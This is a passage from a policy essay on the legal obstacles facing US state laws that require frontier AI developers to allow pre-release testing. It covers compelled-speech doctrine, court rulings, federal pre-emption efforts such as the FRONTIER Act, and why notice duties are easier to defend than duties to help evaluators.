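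Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. A legislature could require developers to publish facts such as "SecureBio tested this model for four days" and leave opinions such as "four days were adequate" to evaluators. Under New York's bill, the evaluator publishes its own report, so the developer doesn't have to say anything. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary of the audit, which gives them a little more to object to.

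Judge Bernal's ruling in the xAI case supports this distinction. According to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*, he thought AB 2013 would probably survive a less demanding test, which asks whether a law advances a substantial interest without excessive burden. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and hadn't published a decision ten days later. If xAI wins, compulsory publication will become harder to defend in California, but the decision will have little bearing on private testing.

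Requiring a developer to build a helpful-only version of a model for testing might raise a free speech problem. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected that code is speech and that the state couldn't compel it to write any. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on the argument, and an AI developer could revive it. A statute would be easier to defend if it required developers to share a helpful-only version when they already had one, and otherwise let evaluators retrain the model themselves on the developer's servers.

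### Federal efforts to override state laws

Even if a state access law survived all these challenges, Congress could override it through pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves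 to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This would probably leave rules on testing before release to the federal government. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

None of these is a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. He is right that an executive order can't repeal one. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it must base its challenge on a constitutional provision or a federal statute.

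Federal pressure can work without a ruling, though. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it and says Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits.

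Recent proposals in Congress would override less state law than earlier ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, in return for audits of the largest developers every six months. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block only state audit duties and new state duties on risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a version with "floor pre-emption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, and the full text wasn't public.

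A federal floor would affect states differently. The Illinois audit is narrower than the federal one would be, so it might well be preempted. California's proposal for testing throughout development goes beyond the bill and would have a good chance of avoiding preemption. But a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Under the bill as Trahan summarizes it, someone, probably a judge, would have to decide which law is more protective overall.

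Neither version is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities make broad pre-emption difficult to pass, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto of a Democratic bill. At a debate on 1 December, Butler and Fiefia both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, while Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, expected some federal movement but wasn't sure how comprehensive it would be (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

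Courts may therefore matter more than Congress to California's plans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plans, expects companies to argue that the plans compel speech and regulate conduct outside the state. The second argument looks hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By analogy, California could probably make testing a condition of selling a model there. It would have more trouble requiring tests of a model that a company trained and used only in another state.

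### Why a duty to inform is easier to defend

Suppose a state requires developers to give accredited evaluators 40 working days' notice of each release. The notice doesn't give anyone the model, so it can't leak the weights, and nobody has to enter the developer's buildings or use its servers. The release date may be commercially sensitive, but it becomes public within two months, and the evaluators can promise to keep it confidential until then.

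The notice is still compelled speech, but it consists of dates and instructions and goes to a small group of specialists. A court would be much more likely to compare it to an ingredients label than to the reports that X had to write about hate speech. To obtain the developer's records and check that the notices had gone out, the regulator would need a procedure that satisfied *Patel*.

A state that also imposes a duty to facilitate faces most of the objections at once. Everything the developer must supply costs money or exposes a secret, and a court will ask why the state needs it. The state can respond with payment, security rules and quick access to a judge, but it must write these measures into the law and pay people to run them.

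Pre-emption is the only objection that applies about equally to the notice and testing duties. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers both risk transparency and auditing, so it could override a state's notice rule as well as its testing rule.

A legislature that expects to be sued may be tempted to keep notice requirements but drop any requirement that companies help evaluators. Something similar happened in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act covered systems used for important decisions, such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".
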